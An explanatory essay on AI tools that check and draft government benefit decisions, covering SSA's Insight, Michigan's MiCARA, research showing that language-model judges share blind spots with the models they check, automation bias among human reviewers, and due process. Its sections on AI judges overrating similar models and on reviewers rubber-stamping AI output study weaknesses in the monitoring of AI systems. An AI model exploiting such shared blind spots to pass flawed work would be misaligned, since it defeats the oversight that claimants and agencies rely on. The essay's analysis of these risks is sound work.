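Suppose a decision writer at the Social Security Administration (SSA) drafts a denial of Ruth's claim and runs it through Insight, the agency's checking tool. According to Glaze and colleagues, the software first extracts the findings from the text. SSA's templates make this much easier because they put the answers to the five disability questions in a fixed order under standard prompts.

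Insight then fetches facts about Ruth from the agency's case systems, such as her date of birth, and calculates others, such as her age at the start and end of the period in dispute. Finally, it runs its checks. Some are fixed rules, and others are models that developers trained on old decisions labelled by staff. Each of the roughly 30 flags marks a possible problem and links to the relevant policy. Insight doesn't suggest corrections, so the writer has to work out what is wrong.

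If the draft lists Ruth's depression as severe but includes no mental limits on her ability to work, a reviewer can see from the draft alone, without opening her medical file, that something may be missing.

But a draft can pass every comparison of this kind and still misstate the record. Suppose Ruth's draft says on one page that she can sit for six hours a day and on another that she has to get up every twenty minutes. A consistency check could catch the conflict. The writer might then go back to the file, find the physical therapist's note on page 640 and correct the six hours. Or the writer might delete the sentence about the twenty minutes, which is quicker. The draft would pass the check either way, but after the deletion it would no longer reflect the therapist's note.

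### The 2019 audit

The best public evidence on Insight is a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The audit reports two internal studies from the office that supports the Appeals Council, where analysts review judges' decisions and recommend whether to uphold them. The larger study covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every analyst could use Insight. Analysts used it 55 to 60% of the time.

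| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases with Insight also took 4.7 fewer days. These are good results, but the analysts chose whether to use the tool, and that choice alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose Insight has no effect at all. Half the analysts are careful and have 8% of their cases sent back, and half are hurried and have 25% sent back. If the careful ones use Insight in 85% of their cases and the hurried ones in 30%, then about 12% of cases with Insight are sent back, against 22% of cases without it.

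The cases in the two groups may have differed too. In 2018 Insight didn't work on partly favourable decisions or dismissals, so unless the researchers excluded these, they all fell into the group without Insight. The 0.9 also counts any false alarm that an analyst accepted as an error.

The smaller study looked at two of the flags and found that more than 86% of their alerts were right. This measures precision but not recall, the share of actual errors that the flags catch. If a flag raises 100 alerts and 86 are right, the decisions may have contained 90 such errors or 900. The closest evidence on recall in the audit is one user's remark that Insight had found no legal errors in a decision that contained a few.

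In the hearing offices, where staff write the decisions, SSA hoped that Insight would reduce remands, the cases that the Appeals Council sends back to a judge. The auditors couldn't tell whether it had, because nobody was tracking remands or comparing drafts written with and without the tool. SSA told them in February 2019 that it could not guarantee a reduction, since many factors affect remands. Hearing offices at first made Insight compulsory only for fully favourable decisions, though they planned to extend the requirement to denials. The compulsory check therefore protected the agency against unsound approvals but did not cover Ruth's denial, which could go out unchecked by the tool.

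Users were fairly positive about Insight. In the auditors' survey, 80% of the 274 respondents who had used it found its alerts accurate. In the hearing offices, however, more users said it slowed them down (16 out of 70) than sped them up (7). One explained that the feedback arrives after the draft is complete, so acting on it means rewriting.

SSA agreed to develop measures of whether Insight was meeting its goals, but few results have become public since. Glaze and colleagues wrote in 2022 that internal studies had linked the tool to better work, but that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands had been limited. The National Academy of Social Insurance found it still in use in 2025 at hearings and at the Appeals Council. SSA's web page on its AI links to a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory, but gives no results for Insight. After eight years in every hearing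 office, the main public evidence for the tool is still a comparison between people who chose to use it and people who didn't.

### Michigan checks food benefits before it pays them

Michigan's newer system, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), checks the evidence as well as the decision, going through SNAP applications line by line and flagging inconsistencies before the state pays. It combines AI with fixed rules and runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. State officials told the news site Michigan Advance that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

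Michigan has a strong reason to check more cases, because it will have to share the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027 unless its payment error rate falls below 6%. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states have rates low enough to avoid this. Michigan's rate was 9.89% in fiscal 2025, and the state is spending $37.5 million to lower it, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). If that works, it will be cheap compared with the errors, which *Michigan's SNAP administration costs to jump $94 million* (Michigan Capitol Confidential, 2026) estimates could cost the state $321 million or more.

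David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* attributes $150,000 in potential payment errors to those reviews, or about $9 per case. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes the same testimony but attributes the sum to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 each. Both accounts describe potential errors, and Blake notes that officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly.

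A wrong flag can do harm even if a caseworker makes the final decision. Suppose Denise, who works irregular shifts, reports an income of $1,900 a month. One of her weekly payslips includes overtime and comes to $620. The software flags a mismatch because that weekly pay would add up to nearly $2,700 a month. The caseworker asks for more payslips. If Denise sends them, she gets the right amount, but if she misses the deadline, the state turns her down even though her household is eligible. The payment error rate leaves out wrongful denials, so hers doesn't raise it.

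The same gap affects which cases the tool checks. Officials describe it as a check before money goes out, but a wrongly rejected applicant has no payment to check. Michigan could also run the software on denials. Checking them matters more there because the state's earlier unemployment fraud system falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Knezek also said the tool helps the department target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* page explains that the rate does not measure fraud and that most errors are unintentional.

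Michigan already has most of what it needs to measure how well MiCARA works. Federal rules require state staff to re-check a random sample of cases every month, and federal staff review about half of those again. The reviews also cover denials, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews*. If reviewers still find payment errors in 8% of the cases that MiCARA passed, for example, the state learns how much the tool misses. In its July 2026 letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, the ACLU of Michigan asked for test results, error rates for applicants with limited English, and the number of reviewed applications that were denied.

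Other states are buying similar tools. Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from the analytics company SAS that gives each case a risk score, so that staff can start with the cases most likely to contain errors. SAS reported that the software helped find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia is paying nearly $900,000 for the same product, and Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the states' systems "untested". That is slightly unfair to Nevada, which has some early results, but a vendor's count of overpayments is a weak test.

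### Standards for intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies also review reports against written standards. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and express uncertainty consistently. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of 55 to 80%. Analysts must not state their confidence in a judgement and its likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

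A language model could check many of these points from the text alone. It could flag a report that uses "likely" in one paragraph and "almost certainly" in another for the same event, or one that never mentions an alternative explanation. This would spare senior reviewers some dull work.

The standard on sources is much harder to check. In 2002 a US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories. A checker with only the estimate could confirm that the text described a source, but not discover that the man's German handlers had doubts about him. To find that out, it would need the original reporting and the correspondence about it, which agencies restrict even among their own analysts. If an intelligence agency gives a checker only finished reports, it gets something much like Insight,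 which is useful for checking consistency but can't assess whether the evidence is any good.

### How well language models judge other models' work

Unlike Insight, a language model with access to Ruth's whole file can look for a page that supports each sentence in the draft, then go through the file for limits on her ability to work and check whether the draft deals with each one. Current models handle long documents well enough to make this worth doing, but the main worry is which errors they miss.

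Researchers have studied this mostly with exam-style questions, where they know the right answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had eleven models judge other models' answers, and compared how well each did on questions that it could answer itself and on questions that it got wrong. All eleven judged better when they could answer the question. For Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, the scores on a measure that combines precision and recall were:

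| | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 97 | 91 |
| Second dataset | 89 | 35 |
| Third dataset | 92 | 17 |

Part of the gap may exist because the questions a model gets wrong are harder for everyone to judge. Even so, if an agency used one model both to draft and to check, the checker would still be weakest on the cases where the draft is most likely to be wrong. The study also found that models that are better at answering are generally better at judging, so today's models should catch many errors that the tested models missed.

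Using a different model as the checker may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest between models from the same company or family. Judges also underrated models better than themselves, so in a benefits office they would wrongly flag good drafts.

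More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted across several generations of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, on tasks where human raters had applied a marking scheme. These tasks are closer to quality review than exam questions are. The AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when the researchers warned them about its known weaknesses and set them to use more effort. More expensive versions from the same vendors did not fix this.

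The researchers couldn't tell why. The models may share habits from training, apply rules too literally, or tend to avoid giving top marks. In some cases the raters disagreed, so an "error" may just be a close call. But whichever explanation is right, an agency would be wrong to treat agreement between two different AI judges as confirmation.

### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, and a second AI checks them all. The checker catches 80% of errors, and staff correct everything it catches. If the checker is equally likely to catch each error, 20 wrong decisions go out, or 2% of the total.

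Now suppose that half of the 100 errors come from a mistake both models make, such as giving no weight to physical therapists' notes. The checker passes all 50 of those and catches 40 of the other 50, so 60 wrong decisions go out. The error rate after checking is 6%, three times as high as before, even though the checker still catches 80% of the errors that the models don't share.

In general, if the drafter's error rate is *e*, the checker is blind to a share *s* of the errors, and it catches a share *c* of the rest, then the rate after checking is

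*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)]

A better checker raises *c*, but the result can't fall below *e* × *s*, which is 5% in this example. Adding a third model with the same blind spot would cut the 60 wrong decisions only to 52. Adding a person who catches half of all errors, whatever their cause, would cut them to 30. So once one AI has checked the drafts, a mediocre reviewer who makes different mistakes helps more than another excellent one that shares the AI's.

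The checker has found 40 errors and missed 60, but the agency may not realise that anything is wrong. Because the checker caught 80% of errors in the vendor's tests, a manager would reasonably calculate that there were 50 errors in total and that ten are left. The checker's reports don't show that there are another 50.

How many errors two systems share depends partly on how the agency sets them up. If the drafter and checker work from the same AI summary of Ruth's file, and the summary leaves out page 640, even a perfect checker will pass the draft. Giving the checker the original file removes that cause of shared errors. Using a model from another company should help somewhat, judging by the research on model families. Giving the checker different instructions might also help, such as telling it to argue for the claimant before it looks at the draft. None of these measures would remove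 an error that both models learned in training.

How well an AI check works also depends on who writes the drafts. When Insight arrived, people wrote the decisions, and a tired writer might apply the wrong age rule, a mistake software rarely makes. An AI checking human work is therefore likely to share fairly few of the writer's errors. As agencies start using language models to write drafts too, the drafter and the checker will have more errors in common, so the same check is likely to catch a smaller share of them.

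### Adding a check or replacing a reviewer

The same 1,000 drafts show how much it matters whether the AI check is added to human review or replaces it. Suppose again that the AI catches 40 of the 100 errors, and that a person who checks a draft against the file catches half of its errors, whatever their type.

| Who checks the drafts | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| A person reads all of them | 50 |
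| AI checks all of them | 60 |
| AI checks all of them and a person reads the flagged ones | at least 60 |
| AI checks all of them, then a person also reads all of them | 30 |
| A person reads a random 5% | 97 or 98 |
| AI checks all of them and a person reads a random 5% | 58 or 59 |

In this example, an agency that replaces full human reading with AI does slightly worse, while an agency that adds the AI check to human reading does much better than with either alone. That gain assumes that the person reads as carefully as before, which may not hold if they have already seen that the software found no problems.

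Few agencies have anyone reading every draft, though. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed 5 to 10% of its draft decisions, and that review had no measurable effect on appeals or reversals. An AI check of every draft is a large improvement over that, and the case for adopting one is strong. An agency might then want to drop the human sample as well, since it catches only one or two extra errors per 1,000 drafts.

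That would save little and lose the agency's best chance of discovering the shared errors. Over twenty batches of 1,000, the people reading the 5% sample would find about 30 errors that the AI had passed, about 25 of them involving physical therapists' notes. Somebody would notice the pattern, and the agency could then correct the instructions and reopen the old cases.

Human quality review is easy to cut because nobody is waiting for the results. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Social Security Administration (SSA) curtailed two of its five quality reviews of hearing decisions in 2016, when it reassigned the staff to help speed up claims. An AI checker gives managers another reason to cut human review. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, a leader of the task force warned that SSA should not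 cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap before safeguards are in place.

### Where the next checker gets its examples

Developers could build Insight because people had spent years recording what was wrong with decisions. As Glaze and colleagues explain, Appeals Council staff entered their reasons for sending cases back into a structured form. The office used these data to see which policies caused the most errors and to train adjudicators. Experienced lawyers then labelled old decisions so that developers could build the flags. If AI takes over the reviewing, the new records of errors will come from the AI and will leave out any errors it can't detect. A model trained on those records won't learn to detect those errors either.

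Language models need fewer labelled examples than Insight did. If a court changes the rules on medical opinions, an agency can rewrite the checker's instructions the same day. But to tell whether the new instructions work, the agency still needs some decisions that knowledgeable people have marked under the new rule.

Software can also narrow what human reviewers see. An inventory from the Social Security Administration lists models that pick out the disability decisions most likely to be wrong and send them for quality review. This is a good use of scarce reviewers, who will find more errors per hour than in a random sample. But if the model rates denials that ignore therapists' notes as unlikely to be wrong, reviewers will rarely see those denials, and the next version of the model will have almost no examples of them to learn from. The agency also can't estimate the overall error rate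 from the reviewed cases, because the model selected them as likely errors.

Appeals provide an outside opinion on only some decisions, because nobody appeals a wrongful approval and many people who are wrongly denied give up. That opinion is also less independent if both levels use the same software, as they do at SSA, where decision writers and Appeals Council analysts both run Insight. A fall in remands could mean that drafts had improved, or that writers had learned to clear the flags analysts would later look at while unflagged errors passed both levels.

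Mistakes in the checking can spread to other systems. According to a Social Security Administration description of Insight's data, the tool produces structured information on the content and quality of decisions, which other systems, including predictive ones, can use. A fraud model that used these data would treat a decision as sound if Insight had wrongly passed it.

People also lose practice. The Appeals Council's staff office cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five, partly through better teaching, but the trainees still learned on real cases. If an agency hires no new reviewers for ten years, most of the people who can tell whether the checker's flags are right will have retired, and training their replacements will take longer than five months if nobody is left to teach them.

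## Does an official who signs off catch the AI's mistakes?

Agencies usually answer worries about AI mistakes by pointing to the official who has to approve the result. That official does sometimes catch them. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described "something completely different", and she noticed because she read it. The interviewee said the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan. That mistake was easy to catch because the whole summary was wrong. Trained professionals often miss a single error in a draft that is otherwise correct.

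### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). A person may act on a tool's wrong advice, or fail to act because the tool raised no alarm. In Ruth Keller's disability case, an examiner might sign a draft that wrongly says she can sit for six hours a day, or might never ask for the pain clinic's records because the software didn't flag them as missing.

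Lack of time is the most obvious reason officials miss mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a debt case. The average file has 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds per page.

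People also stop looking for errors that they rarely find. Suppose an AI drafts five decisions a day for an examiner and gets 2% of them wrong. She gets a wrong draft about once every ten working days. If a proper check takes an hour, she has to spend about 50 hours checking to find each one. Nearly all of her checks find nothing, so checking can seem like a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

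A more accurate tool can still be worth having even if officials catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and officials catch 60% of its errors, 4% of final decisions are wrong. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and officials catch only 20% of its errors, 1.6% are wrong. But with the better tool, sign-off lowers the error rate only from 2% to 1.6%, so the agency shouldn't count it as much of a safeguard.

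People also let more AI mistakes through when correcting them takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 participants to check AI suggestions (the experiment is also described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). When participants had to type in the right value to correct an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, and a bonus payment made no meaningful difference. An approval screen that accepts a draft with one click but requires a written explanation for any change would probably have the same effect as requiring participants to type in the right value.

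Language models may make this worse, because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Officials also have to think about blame. Ruth's examiner can blame the software if she accepts a draft that turns out to be wrong, but if she overrules one that turns out to be right, the file shows that she rejected the correct answer. A practitioner interviewed for *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) expected that it would become clear what the tool had recommended and that "you went and did something else". Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that performance incentives and hierarchy can make it rational to rely on the machine.

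### When people reject good advice

Officials can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

An official who accepts some of the AI's wrong answers and overturns some of its right ones can do worse than either the official or the AI would alone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, an official would decide 850 correctly without help and an AI would decide 900 correctly. If the official reviews the AI's answers and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones but overturns 90 of the 900 right ones, 840 claims are decided correctly.

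Those numbers are invented, but professionals do show both tendencies. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked without AI, some got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others got advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, but the participants followed it as often as those with the fair model followed theirs.

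Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals' choices matched the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Picking applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so the professionals weren't simply following it. But they didn't distinguish good advice from bad. The biased model made their choices more discriminatory, and they also overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences.

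### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
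| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers correctly judged fewer than half of the cases with planted errors. The AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than any agency should tolerate, so the readers' results don't transfer directly to a benefits office. But a lower error rate might not help if people become less careful when errors are rare.

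People trained to use AI can still miss its mistakes. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult error-free answers from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with error-free answers chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the others.

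If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong, or about 54% by the trial's adjusted figures. Even these figures may overstate how well the physicians caught the AI's errors, because some may never have seen them. Nobody had to use ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% did.

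Unlike these comparisons, two other medical studies show how the same people would have done without AI, and in both, bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below its unaided level. In the other, which *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

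Officials may find it especially hard to correct an AI that is too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too low, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. In a benefits office, the nearest equivalent to a score that is too low is a wrongful denial.

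The most encouraging of these results comes from a study of 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Kahn and colleagues had the cadets identify targets, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may explain the difference, though the researchers can't prove it. However, everyone in this experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which an official who opens a finished AI draft has not done.

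### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. The documents rarely cite evidence that this oversight works, and Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably perform the oversight required of them.

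He also argues that such rules legitimize bad tools. Suppose a state wants to buy software that wrongly denies one entitled claimant in ten. Lawmakers would never let it decide alone, so the state promises that an official will approve every denial, and the purchase goes ahead. If officials catch few of the errors, claimants are hardly better off than they would be without the review, but the vendor and the agency can now blame whoever signed. Chen and colleagues found that even minimal human review makes most people see an algorithm's decision as fair, which suggests that the public would accept the arrangement too.

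Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify in writing why the tool suits the decision, with evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. He doesn't want to ban algorithms or remove people from decisions.

One weakness of the older research on automation bias is that much of the evidence comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on work that fitted their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing such work did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker.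 However, wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists reading mammograms, who are also experts doing their usual work.

The Los Angeles court is a stronger counterexample, because people using a well-designed tool there caught most of its mistakes. The court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the debtor has not responded, so nobody argues the other side. Human review without the tool was poor. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, while 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

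The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that makes a recommendation on each legal requirement. It supports each recommendation with quotes or tables that software has matched to the original file, and the user can open the page they came from. The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students using the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and took 26% less time. On most requirements, they did better than either the unaided students or the AI alone. The researchers did not plant any mistakes. The students accepted some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

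So Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. But this tool's work was unusually easy to check, because whether a creditor has documented the date of the last payment is a narrower question than whether Ruth could do a desk job. Even so, students missed half of the defects in the chain of ownership, with or without the AI, though there were only six to find. The aided students also needed a little over four minutes per case, judging by their average time on each of the seven requirements, which is about as long as the court's attorneys have now. If the court halved that time because it had the assistant, it could no longer expect the same result.

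*Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, argues that human oversight serves accountability and empathy as well as catching errors. This is a good reason to keep a person in decisions about asylum or disability. But it doesn't justify a signature from someone who hasn't read the file, because an official who doesn't know the case can't explain the outcome or respond to the claimant's circumstances.

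### Fewer people to do the checking

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), said it was "untenable" for agencies to keep a human in the loop because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, but only if they have minimal privileges and the agency has analysed its networks, manages risk well and monitors the tools continuously.

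Although the USDA oversees food benefits, Rojas was talking about computer systems and did not propose ending human review of anyone's claim. At the same event, an official from Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people in the loop. Still, an agency that admits it has too few reviewers can respond by limiting what its AI may do, and it has more reason to do so than an agency that keeps a reviewer in name only.

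At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Robert Orifici, acting deputy chief information officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI tools support human decisions without replacing them. Another VA official, Margarita Devlin, has told lawmakers that automation only compiles information and "will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that officials also said greater use of AI had not led to more errors, but that Democrats dispute this.

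Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the July hearing, replied that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said that the VA's tools "often produce incorrect information", that examiners feel like unpaid software testers, and that the department punishes them for missing production targets (FedScoop, *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*). In November, employees made similar complaints to Hogan about an automated tool (*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, 2026).

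The figures give some support to both sides. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reported that the VA's accuracy was at its highest in two years, with about 94% of individual medical issues and 84% of whole claims correct. The department has missed its 98% target for individual issues for more than a decade, so AI can't be the original cause of the shortfall. But an average across all claims is weak evidence about the automated ones. In April 2026 the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reported that at least 8,000 automated decisions or letters omitted favourable findings, and that quality review was less rigorous for automated claims than for traditional ones.

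The inspector general also found that automation had processed some claims from beginning to end. That doesn't necessarily contradict Orifici, because he was talking about disability claims and FedScoop reports that these problems occurred in the pension and fiduciary service. The system applies fixed rules and isn't a language model. To settle the dispute, the VA would have to show what share of its tools' errors the examiners correct.

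Staff cuts can reduce checking more than other work. Suppose examiners spend an hour on each claim, 40 minutes gathering evidence and 20 minutes checking it. If the office loses a quarter of its examiners but must decide the same number of claims, they have 45 minutes for each. If gathering still takes 40 minutes, the time for checking falls from 20 minutes to five. If software cuts gathering to 25 minutes, examiners can check as carefully as before. This is the strongest argument for the VA's approach, since 80% of its 600,000 pending claims were waiting for evidence. The argument fails if examiners have to spend the saved time correcting the software's mistakes.

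### What makes a signature a real check

Officials can sign without reading even when no AI is involved. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an employee in Philadelphia who authorised about 85,300 veterans' claims in three years. The employee averaged 4.7 minutes per claim, while colleagues nationally averaged about 21. Auditors sampled 32 decisions and found at least one error in 27, though some errors were procedural and did not affect benefits. They concluded that some of the errors probably occurred because the employee hadn't opened the necessary documents.

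Managers knew about the speed. One regional director used the phrase "Y and fly" for people who approve without reviewing. But this one employee supplied more than 35% of the office's annual target for completed claims, and local managers defended the arrangement. They eventually set a limit of eight to ten claims an hour but didn't check whether the employee opened the documents. An agency that wants officials to read the documents therefore has to set targets that leave time for reading. It can also log which pages officials open, although they can open a page without reading it carefully.

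Officials also need the original record in a form they can search quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations of its reasoning sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers. The Los Angeles assistant instead showed users the quoted passage and let them open its source page with one click. It also worked through a fixed list of requirements and flagged any that lacked evidence, whereas a narrative summary doesn't warn readers about what it leaves out.

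An official who finds a mistake must be free to act on it. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An agency could tell examiners in writing that they may overrule a draft whenever the record supports it, and not count the extra time against their production targets. It should also make agreeing with the AI as much work as disagreeing, for example by asking for a page reference either way. If only disagreeing takes extra effort, Beck and colleagues' results suggest that officials will let more errors through.

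Finally, officials need to learn which errors they have missed. The experiments described here didn't test whether such feedback helps, but without it, careless and careful reviewers get the same response, usually none. The Philadelphia employee met the official quality standard every year because reviewers checked less than 1% of the work. Reviewers normally check three randomly chosen cases a month for each senior employee in that role, or 36 a year. If 2% of an AI's drafts were wrong, those 36 cases would include fewer than one wrong draft a year on average. An examiner who always overlooked physical therapists' notes could sign drafts like Ruth's for years before anyone pointed out the mistake.

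## What does due process require when AI has reviewed the evidence?

An examiner who denies Ruth Keller's disability claim after reading only an AI summary may have broken the law even if the denial is correct. Under due process, the legal duty to decide fairly, she could complain that the examiner never considered her evidence, that nobody showed her the summary so that she could correct it, and that the denial letter doesn't explain why the physical therapist's note made no difference. American and British courts have long held that officials must consider the evidence. Whether claimants have a right to know about the AI is much less settled, and courts have barely begun to deal with AI summaries.

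### Must the official consider the evidence personally?

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments, which New York City had been cutting off before recipients got a hearing. The Court held that recipients must first receive notice of the reasons and a chance to speak to an impartial official and question hostile witnesses. The official must decide only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, then state the reasons and the evidence behind them. (The Court has never squarely decided whether people applying for benefits, as Ruth is, have the same protection as people already receiving them, though most lower courts have said yes.)

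An official can't decide on the evidence without knowing what it is. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take the testimony and sift and analyse the evidence for him, but he had to weigh it himself before deciding.

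An examiner who uses an AI summary to find the important pages in Ruth's file, then reads and weighs them, easily meets this standard. An examiner who reads only the summary is in a weaker position, because no person has gone through the evidence, as people had in the stockyards case. The agency could argue that the AI does the sifting that the Court let subordinates do, and that a current model answers follow-up questions as readily as a junior colleague. The Supreme Court has never said whether software can stand in for the subordinate.

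Proving that an official did not consider the evidence is a bigger obstacle. Before the dispute returned to the Court in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had only dipped into the record to get its drift. The Court ruled against him, but mainly because the staff who had argued the government's side also drafted his findings, and the agents never got a chance to answer those findings. It declined to examine how closely he had studied the evidence, and in 1941 it said that nobody should have questioned him about that. US courts still rarely ask officials how they reached a decision unless there are strong signs of bad faith.

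Ruth may therefore have a right to an examiner who considers page 640 but no practical way to show that hers didn't. Software logs could help. If a log shows that the examiner opened three of 1,100 pages, a court can consider that evidence of what the examiner did without asking what the examiner was thinking.

An American case about cancelled research grants shows how hard it can be to prove who made a decision. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit, picked them. For grants that the agency's staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a DOGE official gave ChatGPT a short description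 and asked whether the project related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI, and he required an answer of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes.

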